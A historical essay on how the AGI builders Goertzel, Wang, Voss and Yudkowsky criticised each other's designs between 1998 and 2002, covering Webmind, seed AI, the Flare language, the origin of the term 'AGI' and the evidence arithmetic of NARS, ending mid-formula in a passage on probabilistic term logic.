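# How small artificial general intelligence projects criticised each other, 1998 to 2002

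## The builders, their projects and the mailing lists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer program that can solve many kinds of problem in many settings, including kinds its makers did not foresee. Around 2000, most artificial intelligence researchers wrote programs for one job each, and those who privately hoped for a thinking machine tended to keep quiet to protect their reputations. A few people outside the large laboratories pursued AGI openly. Between 1998 and 2002 they founded small companies and a research institute, and they judged each other's designs in long messages on mailing lists, usually before anyone had a finished program to test. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky did much of the arguing. Two of them had worked at the same firm, and by 2002 all four had a place in the same planned book.

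### The four builders

Goertzel was a mathematician with a doctorate from Temple University in Philadelphia, awarded in 1989 for work on global optimisation (Goertzel, 2021). He later told Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him for the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, that he avoided a doctorate in AI because the academic field had so little to do with the "real AI" he wanted to build. After teaching at universities for some years, he started a company, Intelligenesis, later Webmind, with five co-founders. The family of one of them, the former market analyst Lisa Pazer, provided the first funding in early 1998, enough for a few months. A Wall Street Journal column then attracted private investors, and venture capital followed in 1999. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) says that the company had 130 staff at its peak, including 60 in Brazil, and that the team working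 on the AI program itself never exceeded 45.

Webmind ran out of money and closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel took a research post at the University of New Mexico that September and continued with a new design, Novamente, alongside former Webmind colleagues. In February 2002 he wrote an unusually frank recruiting message, *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002). He said that eight people were splitting their time between AI and commercial data mining, that about a fifth of the system was in place, and that anyone who joined would receive shares instead of a salary.

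Wang came to the same company with his own design. He had earned a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University in 1995 under Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. His dissertation presented NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, a program that reasons with limited knowledge and limited computing resources. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists his posts at Goertzel's firm as senior software engineer from April 1998, director of artificial intelligence from January 1999, and director of research from January 2000 until the firm closed in April 2001. Goertzel called him the company's first paid employee and called NARS his "second favorite AI system". NARS remained a small project. Wang demonstrated version 4.1 at the American national AI conference in July 2000, and he is the sole author of every paper he lists for 1998 to 2002. He taught at Temple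 University from July 2001.

According to CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai*, Voss trained in electronics, moved into software, and took his first software company from nothing to a stock-market flotation with 400 people in seven years. He had studied intelligence independently since the early 1990s. On 10 December 2001, he announced a company to develop and sell a general intelligence "engine" in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* (Voss, 2001), and asked for staff, partners and investors. He wrote that programmers needed no experience of AI because the project covered new territory. A year later, in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002), he sought one or two full-time people in Los Angeles, paid mostly in equity.

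Yudkowsky was the youngest of the four and had no university degree. In May 2000 he published version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long essay on how to build a general intelligence, but he had no program. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's later name, dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000. The institute was a non-profit funded by donations, and Yudkowsky was its research fellow.

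By early 2002, nobody in the group had a payroll close to Webmind's, and both Goertzel and Voss were looking for helpers on mailing lists that the others read, so criticism could affect their recruiting. In his message asking for volunteers, Goertzel said he respected the thinking of Yudkowsky, Voss and Shane Legg, a former Webmind researcher, but that Novamente was "considerably further along than their projects are". He granted that whether it was further along in the right direction would remain a matter of opinion until the project succeeded or failed.

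### The terms they used

Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin, who had run Webmind's Brazilian team, drew the basic contrast between general and narrow AI in the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a book they edited together. They defined narrow AI as programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. A general system must handle varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones that it had no information about when its makers built it. It would have to learn medicine from experience, for example, whereas a chess program cannot take up medicine unless someone writes it a medical program. The difference is one of degree, since no real system will ever be totally general, as Goertzel later conceded in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In messages from before 2002, "real AI" usually means the general kind.

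A *seed AI* is a program designed to improve itself. In May 2000 the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* included Yudkowsky's short definition of it as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Suppose such a program finds a better way to search its memory and rewrites itself to use it. The new version may be a slightly better programmer, so it may find an improvement that the old version missed, and the cycle repeats. The gains might shrink or grow from round to round. In a *hard takeoff*, they grow so fast that the program goes from roughly human to far greater intelligence in a very short time. Goertzel expected Novamente, once completed, to be "a seed AI capable of initiating a hard takeoff".

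Anyone who takes that prospect seriously has to ask what goals such a program would have. A *supergoal* is a goal the program pursues for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is one it pursues only because it serves another goal. A program with the supergoal of curing a disease might adopt the subgoal of obtaining laboratory equipment, and it ought to drop that subgoal once the equipment stops helping. A mistake in the supergoal is worse than one in a subgoal, because every subgoal derived from the supergoal inherits the mistake, and in a self-modifying program the next version may inherit it too. Yudkowsky used the term *Friendly AI* for an AI whose goals benefit people and continue to do so as it changes itself. In June 2001 he published a book-length work on the subject, *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI).

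### Where they argued

The Extropians list was the oldest of the three forums. The Extropy Institute, an organisation of people who hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology, launched it in the 1990s, and surviving messages go back at least to 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects that included AI, cryonics, nanotechnology and politics. In September 1998, members debated the "singularity", the point at which minds greater than human ones would transform the world. The selection of messages from that debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes contributions from the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had made the idea famous.

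In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, introduced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity. He called the Extropians list its "original parent" and passed on a complaint that members there spent too little time on practical matters. The new list was a forerunner of SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the top level of his scale for how startling a view of the future is. SL4's first message dates from 6 February 2000, and by February 2002 Goertzel, Voss and Legg were all members. The list had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. He also took part in many of the arguments there.

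The third forum was Goertzel's AGI list. He later wrote that he started it in 2004, but he must have misremembered or had some later relaunch in mind, because he was already writing long messages to it in October 2002. At the beginning of November he was arguing there with James Rogers, one of his more persistent correspondents. The list therefore dates from the end of the period, and anyone looking for the quarrels of 2000 and 2001 has to search the two older lists.

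### A book of rivals and a name for the field

Goertzel and Pennachin also planned a book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* and asked people with competing designs to write the chapters. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to foster such work in general, but that a main aim was to make it easier to attract money or volunteers to his own projects.

Goertzel and Pennachin contributed a chapter on Novamente to the book and also edited Wang's chapter on NARS, Voss's on what he called the direct path to AGI, and a long theoretical chapter by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2002) announced a public draft of his chapter on 21 April 2002, in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, so readers of the lists could attack it well before the book existed. A month later Goertzel (2002) circulated a questionnaire for comparing designs, in *Questions about any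 Would-Be AGI System*. He admitted that it leaned towards his own interests, asked for comments on the questions first, and promised to answer them for Novamente and to press other designers to do the same. The questionnaire was a sensible idea because each builder otherwise tended to judge the others by his own theory. In the published preface, the editors acknowledge that many of the contributors disagree with them.

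The title changed from "Real AI" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and the participants disagree about how. In his written account, Goertzel says that he found "Real AI" too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions "in 2002 or so", and that Legg proposed the new title. He was already crediting Legg in the autumn of 2002. Years later, on the AI Podcast, in *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he was less certain. He said that either Legg or Voss had come up with the term and that both might now believe they had invented it, while Wang had preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. Voss wrote in a 2017 blog post, retold in *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Peter Voss*, dates this to 2001.

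On 10 December 2001 Voss wrote only of "general intelligence". On 23 December Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, invited the Extropians list to hear about his company's "AGI model" and spelled out the abbreviation. That is the earliest dated use found within the group, so the term had appeared there by the end of 2001, but it does not show that Voss thought of it. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, work on the book began in 2001, so the email discussion about its title may have taken place late that year. Voss may have picked up Legg's suggestion from that discussion, or he may equally have brought the term to it himself. The researcher Mark Gubrud had used the phrase before any of them, in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks, as Goertzel acknowledged once he learned of it.

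The change from "Real AI" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) took several months. In February 2002 Goertzel was still recruiting for "Real AI". In April the planned book had the old term in its title and the new one in its subtitle, and in May his questionnaire used "AGI" in its heading. The new name was less provocative than "Real AI", to which people who worked on narrow AI could fairly reply that their programs were real too. It also recalled the "g factor", the psychologists' term for general intelligence. "Strong AI" was available, but philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines can have minds.

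### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1998 | Goertzel's company receives its first money; Wang joins in April |
| September 1998 | Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky and others debate the singularity on the Extropians list |
| 6 February 2000 | First message on SL4 |
| 18 May 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes *Coding a Transhuman AI* 2.0a |
| 27 July 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute |
| 2 April 2001 | Webmind closes |
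| June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 10 December 2001 | Voss announces his company |
| 23 December 2001 | Voss uses the abbreviation "AGI" on the Extropians list |
| 28 February 2002 | Goertzel seeks volunteers for Novamente on SL4 |
| 21 April 2002 | Yudkowsky releases the draft of his chapter |
| 20 May 2002 | Goertzel circulates his questions for comparing designs |
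| October 2002 | Goertzel and others are debating on the AGI list |

### Gaps in the record

The participants' later recollections are a poor guide to this chronology. They disagree even about the date of the book, which Goertzel places in 2005 and Wang in 2006, while the copyright page gives 2007. Dated messages are better evidence, but the public archives preserve much of what people posted to the lists and very little of what they wrote to each other privately, so an objection sometimes survives without its answer. The emails about the book's title are among those missing. A larger gap comes from the three years that Wang and Goertzel spent at the same company, where they could settle disagreements about reasoning in conversation, leaving only what they later chose to publish or post.

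Secrecy limits the evidence further. Novamente's design was set out in an unpublished 300-page manuscript, which newcomers could read only after signing a non-disclosure document. Goertzel also kept the code proprietary, partly because he thought investors would prefer it. In February 2002 he said that nobody outside the project knew enough to assess the design, not even former Webmind staff, because the team had rethought so much since the company closed. Critics on SL4 therefore had to work from his summaries, and when he replied that they had misunderstood Novamente, other readers could not check whether he was right.

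## Webmind's code and Yudkowsky's unbuilt design

When Webmind closed in April 2001, Goertzel had three quarters of a million lines of code and a theory of mind that he expected the code to confirm. Yudkowsky had published a long account of his own theory on the web but had not started a program. Neither could demonstrate a machine that thought. Their claims need different tests, because an unfinished program can fail for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, while a design on paper can't be tested by running it.

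### A network of nodes and links

Goertzel had worked out his theory, the psynet model, in four academic books before he founded the company. In this model a mind is a network of small "actors", each of which looks for patterns in the others and creates new actors to stand for the patterns it finds. Such a network perceives, remembers and reasons if it contains the right kinds of actor. Goertzel finished *Digital Intuition*, an overview of the design, while the company was filing for bankruptcy. In it he described the model as a conceptual framework and granted that a vast number of possible AI systems would be compatible with it. That is a weakness in a theory, because the failure of any one of those systems cannot count for much against it.

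In the program, a *node* stood for a concept, a word, a text, a table of figures or an action. A *link* recorded a relationship between nodes and usually carried two numbers, one for the strength of the relationship and one for the system's confidence in that strength. If the program had read only three articles, and all of them connected rising interest rates with falling bank shares, the link between those two nodes might have a high strength and a low confidence. Small mobile programs called wanderers travelled along the links and added new ones where they found further relationships.

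A quantity called activation flowed through the network and determined which nodes the computer worked on. Some of this flow was spontaneous, as when one idea reminds a person of another. The rest served goals. A goal activated whatever helped to achieve it, and the system recorded what had helped. The main goal was to answer users' questions well. The program could measure its success by asking the user or by counting how often the user had to rephrase the question.

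When a user typed in a question, the system created a node for it. The node sent out mobile actors, which built links between it and other nodes in the network. Activation then spread along the links, and after a certain time the system returned the relevant nodes with the most activation as the answer. Goertzel also described a proprietary technique for keeping the activity from different questions separate, so that hundreds or thousands of trains of thought could run at once.

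Webmind had modules on top of its general network for language, reasoning, numerical data, grouping things into categories, evolving new procedures, modelling users and modelling the system itself. The reasoning module came in two versions, one based on Wang's NARS and one on probability theory. The modules had to work together. Loose associations found by one process would guide the reasoning module, and an evolutionary process would propose new concepts for it to evaluate. Goertzel conceded that a single actor might be no cleverer than a competing AI product. His whole case depends on his expectation that a much greater intelligence would emerge once the actors all learned from one another.

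The modules were a retreat from an earlier and simpler plan. Goertzel's first prototype, in 1994, ran out of memory and did nothing interesting. The version of 1997 and early 1998 used a small assortment of general-purpose actors, but the team found that this would not work with their processing power and memory. They switched to modules in late summer 1998, reasoning that the human brain also has specialised wiring. Goertzel called the change an augmentation of the psynet model rather than a refutation. A second retreat was under way when the company closed. By then he estimated that about 80 per cent of mental processes did not need the full network, and the team planned to move them into faster, specialised programs. He insisted that the remaining 20 per cent were the crux of the mind. Even so, each redesign had left less of the work to the free interaction from which intelligence was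 expected to emerge.

### What had run by March 2001

In March 2001 Goertzel wrote that his team of roughly 45 had been at work since mid-1998. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) put the peak at 50. Goertzel estimated that within one to three years the team would complete a program able to hold highly intelligent conversations in English about its own discoveries, and that a version able to rewrite its own source code would take another one to three years. The company's schedule set the conversational version for autumn 2002 and the self-optimising one for December 2003. He called these "very gutsy claims" and acknowledged that AI had a long history of similar claims that came to nothing. He was confident because the design now looked complete and because, "in theory", the team had written 85 to 90 per cent of the necessary code.

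His own documents allow a more careful breakdown.

| Part of the project | State in spring 2001 |
|---|---|
| The core network and all the modules | Coded and running together in version 0.5, but far too slow |
| Finding relationships between words and concepts | Coded and in use to improve document indexing; rigorous testing now under way |
| Market prediction and text classification | Coded, tested and offered to customers, as simpler separate programs |
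| Learning by interacting with people in a simulated world | Interface built; learning not yet working |
| Conversation in English | Designed and scheduled |
| Understanding and rewriting its own code | Designed in outline; conversion of a library of formal mathematics begun |

Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to bring all the modules together. It held millions of nodes and billions of links. According to Goertzel, it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. The system had hundreds of parameters that affected each other, such as how speculative its inferences should be. Finding good values required many experiments, and the program was too slow to run them. Programmers tuned the parameters and fixed bugs at the same time, which makes it very hard to tell whether a poor answer comes from a bug, a parameter or the theory.

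Goertzel's most damaging admission, made in a parenthesis, was that the team had implemented a wide variety of AI processes but, for reasons of efficiency, had not tested all of them in realistic situations "or in interesting combinations". This was damaging because his theory was about combinations. An obvious test would have been to run the modules separately and then together on the same problems, to see whether combining them made anything new possible. Nothing in his accounts suggests that the team ever did this.

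The results that came in were for narrow tasks, which the team found it could do without most of the engine. A simpler program predicted markets well enough to become a product, and the text classifier used fairly standard machine learning with some pieces of the engine's code. Goertzel claimed 98 per cent accuracy for the classifier, against 40 to 60 per cent for its competitors, but did not describe the test. He could fairly reply that sorting documents doesn't require a general mind, and he did argue that the best way to build one mental faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into an integrated system. If so, the products' success is not evidence for the integrated system either.

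The figure of 85 to 90 per cent measures how much of the code had been written. Around the time of the closure, one of the Brazilian engineers recoded the most critical parts of the system's thinking in about 5,000 lines of C. The existing program had more than 750,000 lines of Java, most of which dealt with matters such as communication between machines. If the critical parts of the thinking fit into less than one per cent of the code, the proportion of code written is a very poor measure of how much of the problem had been solved. By 9 April, Goertzel was calling the machine three-quarters finished. Ten months later, he estimated that only about a fifth of Novamente was in place. The two designs differ, so these estimates are not directly comparable, but most of what looked nearly complete in March 2001 evidently had to be redone.

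### Why the company closed

Goertzel attributed the bankruptcy mostly to money problems. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, then withdrew after eight months of negotiation. Webmind lined up other investors, but a major part of that round fell through after a minor scandal about one of them reached the news. Meanwhile, the internet firms that might have bought Webmind's products were laying off staff. Goertzel also blamed himself and his colleagues for marketing the products badly, having no spin-off that was easy to sell, and taking too long to learn that customers would pay for help using the software.

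Goertzel did not think the research could have gone faster, because creative research is "inherently inefficient". His account explains convincingly why the company failed that month, and it is franker than most founders would manage a week after the event. It is less reliable on the state of the design, because he was looking for new investors when he wrote it. In the same month he promised a first version of the thinking machine within 18 to 24 months of funding.

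He compared the project to a team of engineers who have built all of the world's first rocket except the nosecone when the investors lose interest and suggest making refrigerators. The comparison assumes that Webmind would have worked once finished, which he still needed to prove. Rocket engineers can calculate the thrust of an engine and the weight it must lift, so they have good reason to think that an unfinished rocket will fly. But nobody could calculate whether a few billion links would become intelligent. Two of his own technical staff found Webmind's design too complicated and left to build their own thinking machines, and one expected to finish in three months.

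### *Coding a Transhuman AI*

Goertzel surveyed his competitors that April, including the common-sense database Cyc, the MIT robot Cog and Hugo de Garis's artificial brain. He concluded that there was "simply no evidence" that anyone else had a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind. He left out Yudkowsky, who had been publishing such a design in instalments for two and a half years.

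The first instalment came out of the singularity debate of 1998. Max More, the founder of the Extropy Institute, had challenged the claim that an AI with human abilities would soon lead to one with greater abilities. Yudkowsky began listing everything that would affect such a program's development, then decided to make the list a separate page. Yudkowsky (1998) announced it on 7 September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* as about half complete at 210 kilobytes, with sections on seed AI, symbols and memory, goals, and compilers that process themselves. Version 2.0a followed in May 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) introduced it in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He added that the published part was only the beginning, though he considered the finished sections complete in themselves. In 2001 he reworked the essay as *General Intelligence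 and Seed AI*, and the DGI paper of 2002 developed from the same ideas.

Yudkowsky thought that most AI researchers had tried to imitate thoughts while ignoring what thoughts are made of. He argued that people notice their thoughts and the words that express them, but not the layers underneath: the brain's equivalent of source code, the senses, and the contents of concepts. He thought those layers held three-quarters of the complexity of thought. In his view, a program that manipulates statements about cats lacks nearly everything that lets a person think about a cat. His AI would therefore need senses of its own. The most important would be a sense for computer code, because the AI had to improve itself.

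Yudkowsky (2000) called this sense for code the codic cortex and, in *What is a codic cortex?*, meant the analogy with the brain's visual cortex to be exact. When a person looks at a knife, the visual system detects contrasts and edges, then builds up larger features, before the person thinks about what the sharp edge is for. A codic cortex would likewise pick out small features of a program, then medium-sized and large ones, before the AI thought about the program's purpose. Human programmers have no such sense and must work out the structure of code by deliberate reasoning. An AI with a codic cortex might immediately see structure that takes a programmer an afternoon to work out, and it could apply that advantage to its own code.

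As early as June 1999, a reader named Emlyn O'Regan had asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building his design. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, answered that he first needed enormous computing power, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community. He was therefore taking an indirect route and working on a programming language. The language would encourage software that becomes better, not just faster, on a bigger computer. Ordinary word processors and accounting programs would then need powerful machines, so the hardware industry would keep producing the computers the AI required.

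He soon dropped much of it. In a later note to *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy document, Yudkowsky wrote that he understood seed AI better after the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and that it might need fewer resources than he had thought. Goertzel's estimates rose. He started in 1998 with enough money for a few months, and by 2001 he wished he had raised enough for five years. Yudkowsky's design was still on paper, so he could lower his estimate whenever he had a good idea, without running into practical problems such as a lack of memory.

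### Atkins's objections and the Flare language

Samantha Atkins, a software developer, pressed Yudkowsky on this in September 2000. He had called superintelligence "solid" compared with a network of cooperating humans, and she asked how he could say so with a straight face when all he had was theory, good intentions and optimism. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, replied that she had misunderstood him. He meant that a superintelligence, once it existed, would be a stable state for a civilisation, not that it would be easy to develop. The distinction is fair, but it does not address her point about the missing evidence.

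Atkins also asked Yudkowsky what right he had to keep the technology secret, and why he thought his small group could do without scrutiny from other programmers. Yudkowsky no longer favoured open source by then. His first reason was that half-finished stages of a seed AI might cause economic upheaval, which humanity could avoid if the final stage came soon enough. He was also no longer sure that an AI industry would help much. He complained that few readers had shown that they understood the pattern of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and wrote, "I have yet to witness a single person go on and extend the pattern".

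The complaint could reflect a fault in the readers or in the essay. Version 2.0a was only four months old, long, and full of invented terms, and people who could have extended it had other work. But when a design is definite enough to build from, a competent stranger can usually continue some part of it, as the programmers in Brazil did with Goertzel's code. If only the author knows the next step, part of the design is still in his head. Yudkowsky did not consider that explanation in his reply. His decision to develop the AI in private also made it less likely that anyone would prove him wrong about his readers.

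The programming language, at least, was to be open to all. The Singularity Institute launched it in July 2001 under the name Flare, led by the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. The Singularity Institute (2001) described Flare as a proposal for the first "annotative" language. Most programs are plain text, and a note that one tool inserts may confuse another. Flare would store the program and its data in XML, a format of nested labels that lets anyone add more labels without disturbing what is already there. A piece of code might then carry a record of how often it had failed, which a self-improving program could use to decide what to rewrite. In *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that existing tools were inadequate for AI and that Flare would let an AI examine and modify its own source code.

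Atkins was still as unimpressed as she had been the year before. XML exists to carry data between different systems, and Atkins (2001), in *Re: PROJ: Flare*, could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to write something as sophisticated as a superintelligence. Her objection is strong where speed matters, and Webmind had just shown how much it does. It is weaker against the underlying idea, since a program could keep its annotations in a more compact form and use XML only for storage. Nobody tested either argument. In "Earth needs Flare", the foreword to *Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. The project listed five team members and many proposed features, but it seems to have produced no working language.

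### What a design can show before anyone builds it

A written design can be useful even if nobody has built it. Yudkowsky specified that the features of code belong in a codic cortex and that goals do not, so a critic could argue with him about it. Readers could also look for contradictions and gaps, which outsiders could not do with Webmind because Goertzel kept its full design confidential, as he later did with Novamente's. Revising an essay also takes far less work than revising a program. Webmind's team spent the autumn of 1999 and part of 2000 rewriting the core of its system, and more thought at the start might have avoided some of that work.

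But the essay could not show that the codic cortex was possible. Yudkowsky modelled it on the scientist David Marr's account of vision as a series of steps from points of light to solid objects. Marr's approach had produced working algorithms, some of which turned out to match what neurons do. Nothing comparable existed for code. In his reply to O'Regan, Yudkowsky wrote that he needed the equivalent of Marr's intermediate stage for code, so the central component of the design had not yet been invented.

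Goertzel believed that his team had made many discoveries "that you just don't make until you actually start building". The record supports him. Nobody on the team had predicted how long the engineering would take or how badly the parameters would interact. They had also hoped the program could learn language simply by finding patterns in texts, which it could not do at the time. Webmind's code therefore gave Goertzel good evidence about how hard the task was, which Yudkowsky lacked, but neither man had evidence that his theory of mind was true.

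### How Yudkowsky judged weaker projects

By February 2002 Yudkowsky had thought about this difficulty himself. In Yudkowsky (2002), *Re: Hermits and Cranks (fwd)*, he doubted that it was legitimate to call anyone working on AI a crank, because he thought a "crackpot" had to depart from an established science. A physics crank, he reasoned, contradicts established experiments and well-confirmed theories. In AI, the researchers who believed they had a general theory of intelligence were all arguing with each other, and the rest were lamenting that the field had none. He still did not hesitate to call a theory stupid or wrong, and he called a fellow enthusiast, Alan Grimes, an idiot.

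Yudkowsky's main example was GAC, Christopher McKinstry's plan to collect a huge database of statements that people had marked as true or false. He considered it "probably the worst AI theory in human history". Yet he admitted that the "almost-nonexistent body of established theory" did not rule out that a large enough database of yes-or-no questions might produce general intelligence. The only person he would confidently call an AI crackpot was Arthur Murray, who promoted his own theory of mind under the name Mentifex. He gave no reasons for this exception in that message.

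He conceded more than he needed to about McKinstry. One can criticise the database without any general theory of intelligence. Volunteers could only ever mark a tiny fraction of the possible sentences, so almost every new question would be missing from the database. Answering it would require some method for working out new answers from old ones, and that method would have to supply the intelligence. In the same way, one can ask what Webmind's links add that its separate modules lack, and who will find the features for the codic cortex.

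The admission also applies to Yudkowsky's own work. If there was too little theory in 2002 to rule out a list of yes-or-no questions, there was too little to confirm *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and the announcement that the theory of general intelligence had arrived was at best premature. He did not draw that conclusion in the message, but his willingness to admit the lack of theory compares well with Goertzel's remark, ten months earlier, that he had no serious competitors.

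### A sceptic on the AGI list

Goertzel faced a more basic challenge in the autumn of 2002, when David Noziglia told the AGI list that the undertaking had the wrong name and could not succeed. He argued that human intelligence is a collection of tools for particular tasks, and that the idea of a single general factor behind it is discredited. He accepted that people could build and coordinate such tools, but believed that the AGI builders really wanted artificial consciousness, which no assembly of finite programs could provide.

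Goertzel answered the first point well. He replied that whether one number can measure a person's intelligence is a different question from whether a system can deal with many kinds of problem. He added that humans plainly deal with more kinds than the chess computer Deep Blue, even though much of human intelligence is specialised for seeing and for dealing with other people.

He also denied that he was collecting narrow tools in the hope that they would add up to a mind. He said that Novamente had a coherent overall design, which the team was coding and testing step by step. He had made the same claim about Webmind. On consciousness, he thought that everything is conscious to some small degree and that a generally intelligent machine would be conscious without any special effort by its builders. He had once shared Noziglia's belief that computation cannot produce consciousness, but had changed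 his mind. His reasons, which he admitted would probably not convince anyone, do not refute Noziglia, but they explain why he felt free to build first. He thought people could make a conscious machine without fully understanding consciousness.

### What became of the two lines of work

The conversational program that Goertzel had forecast for 2002 to 2004 did not appear. Novamente succeeded Webmind, and in 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released part of Novamente's code as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Goertzel had thus adopted the open development that Atkins had urged on Yudkowsky. OpenCog, later completely redesigned as OpenCog Hyperon, kept the idea of many different processes working on one shared network of knowledge. It too has yet to produce the general intelligence its founders hoped for.

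The most capable general systems of 2026 descend from neither project. They are large neural networks that learned language mostly from enormous amounts of text, which is roughly what Webmind's team had tried and given up around 1999. That failure had seemed to show that a program must learn language by interacting with others in a shared world. It now looks more like a result of the methods and computers of the time. The builders of an unfinished program can misjudge which ideas are hopeless as easily as they can misjudge which are nearly complete.

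Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute never built its seed AI. An old version of *Seed AI*, an article in the online encyclopedia of LessWrong, a community he founded, lists the institute, OpenCog and Voss's company Adaptive AI as organisations pursuing the goal, and states that no seed AI is known to exist. An editor later marked the article as needing an update because it still described the institute as trying to build one. In late 2025 AI researchers were still debating whether to aim for systems that improve themselves without human involvement or systems that do research together with people.

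## Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel on reasoning under uncertainty

Webmind's two leading theorists, Wang and Goertzel, favoured different versions of its reasoning module. Both versions combined a few links from the network into a new one and calculated its strength and reliability. Wang's version used NARS, while Goertzel's used probabilistic term logic (PTL), which he developed with Jeff Pressing, a physicist and cognitive scientist at the company.

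Wang and Goertzel agreed on why a mind needs to reason. Goertzel's explanation was that it forgets. If a mind remembered every bird it had seen, it could look up whether birds fall. Because its memory is limited, it discards most of those observations and keeps the general statements that birds fly and that flying objects can fall, from which it has to infer that birds can fall. This conclusion is uncertain because the general statements are, and Wang and Goertzel disagreed about how to calculate that uncertainty.

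### Intelligence with too little knowledge

Wang defined intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. He had written a paper on this working definition by 1994. "Insufficient" means that the system has finite computing power, that new questions can arrive at any moment and need answers in limited time, and that nobody can predict what they will be about. A program that sorts names alphabetically is useful but not intelligent by this standard, because its programmer gave it everything it needs. Goertzel measured intelligence by the complexity of the goals a system can achieve.

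Wang's definition explains most of his design. If knowledge is always incomplete, the system cannot treat any statement about the world as an axiom, which is why he called it non-axiomatic. If computing power is always short, the system cannot check each new belief against all the others. NARS therefore works in small steps on a few statements at a time and has to tolerate contradictions it hasn't yet detected.

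He also concluded that an AI should use one reasoning system for everything. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, an annotated list of his publications, he sums up one paper by claiming that AI "should, and can, be treated as a whole". In Wang's view, learning, categorizing and planning all consist of drawing conclusions from limited experience, so one set of rules can cover them. The system can then use what it concluded while learning to make plans, without translating it first.

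By July 1998, three months after he joined Goertzel's company, Wang had a version of NARS that anyone could run in a web browser. *Demo available* (Wang, 1998) listed what it could do, including deduction, induction, analogy and the revision of earlier beliefs. The core of NARS was a working program, but the examples on the web page only illustrated its rules and could not show whether they would work with a large body of knowledge.

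### How NARS counts evidence

The basic statement in NARS has the form S → P, which means roughly that S is a kind of P. Wang built his system on this relation in *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic* (1994). Such statements belong to *term logic*, the tradition that began with Aristotle's syllogisms, in which two premises that share a term yield a conclusion about the other two terms.

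Two kinds of evidence bear on S → P: whether known instances of S are also instances of P, and whether known properties of P are also properties of S. Suppose the system has records of four penguins, all classed as birds, and of three properties of birds: feathers, eggs and flight. The four penguins, feathers and eggs are evidence for "penguins are birds" and flight is evidence against it, so six of the seven pieces of evidence are favourable. An ordinary probability would be 1, because it would count only the penguins. Wang wanted a single measure to cover both how often something is true and how typical a case it is.

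Each statement carries two numbers. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ the favourable part, the *frequency* is

f = w⁺/w

and the *confidence* is

c = w/(w + k)

where k is a constant, usually a small number such as 1. The frequency records which way the evidence points, and the confidence records how much of it there is. Confidence rises with every observation but never reaches 1, since more evidence may always arrive.

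Suppose one observer has seen 10 swans, 8 of them white, and another has seen 2, 1 of them white. With k = 1, the first report has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. The second has a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 2/3. To pool them, NARS adds up the evidence, which gives 9 white swans out of 12. The new frequency is 9/12 = 0.75 and the confidence is 12/13, or about 0.92. *NARS as an AGI*, the notes for a course on Wang's system, describes the result as a weighted average that is more certain than either premise. The two reports must be about different swans, or the system would count the same evidence twice.

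The confidence also shows how far the frequency could move. If the next k observations all contradict the statement, the frequency falls to 9/13, and if they all support it, the frequency rises to 10/13. The gap between those limits is 1/13, which equals 1 − c.

The constant k sets how cautious the system is, and the logic does not determine its correct value. Wang illustrates its effect with a choice between one answer that has been right 19 times out of 20 and another that has been right n times out of n. NARS compares such answers by their expectation, c(f − ½) + ½, which pulls the frequency towards one half when evidence is scarce. The perfect record scores higher once n reaches 7 if k = 1, but only once n reaches 16 if k = 10.

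### Probabilistic term logic

PTL works on the same kind of statement but treats its strength as a conditional probability: the strength of A → B is the proportion of As that are Bs. It also needs a base rate for each term, meaning the proportion of all things that fall under it. Writing s_AB for the strength of A → B and s_B for the base rate of B, the rule for deducing A → C from A → B and B → C is

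s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

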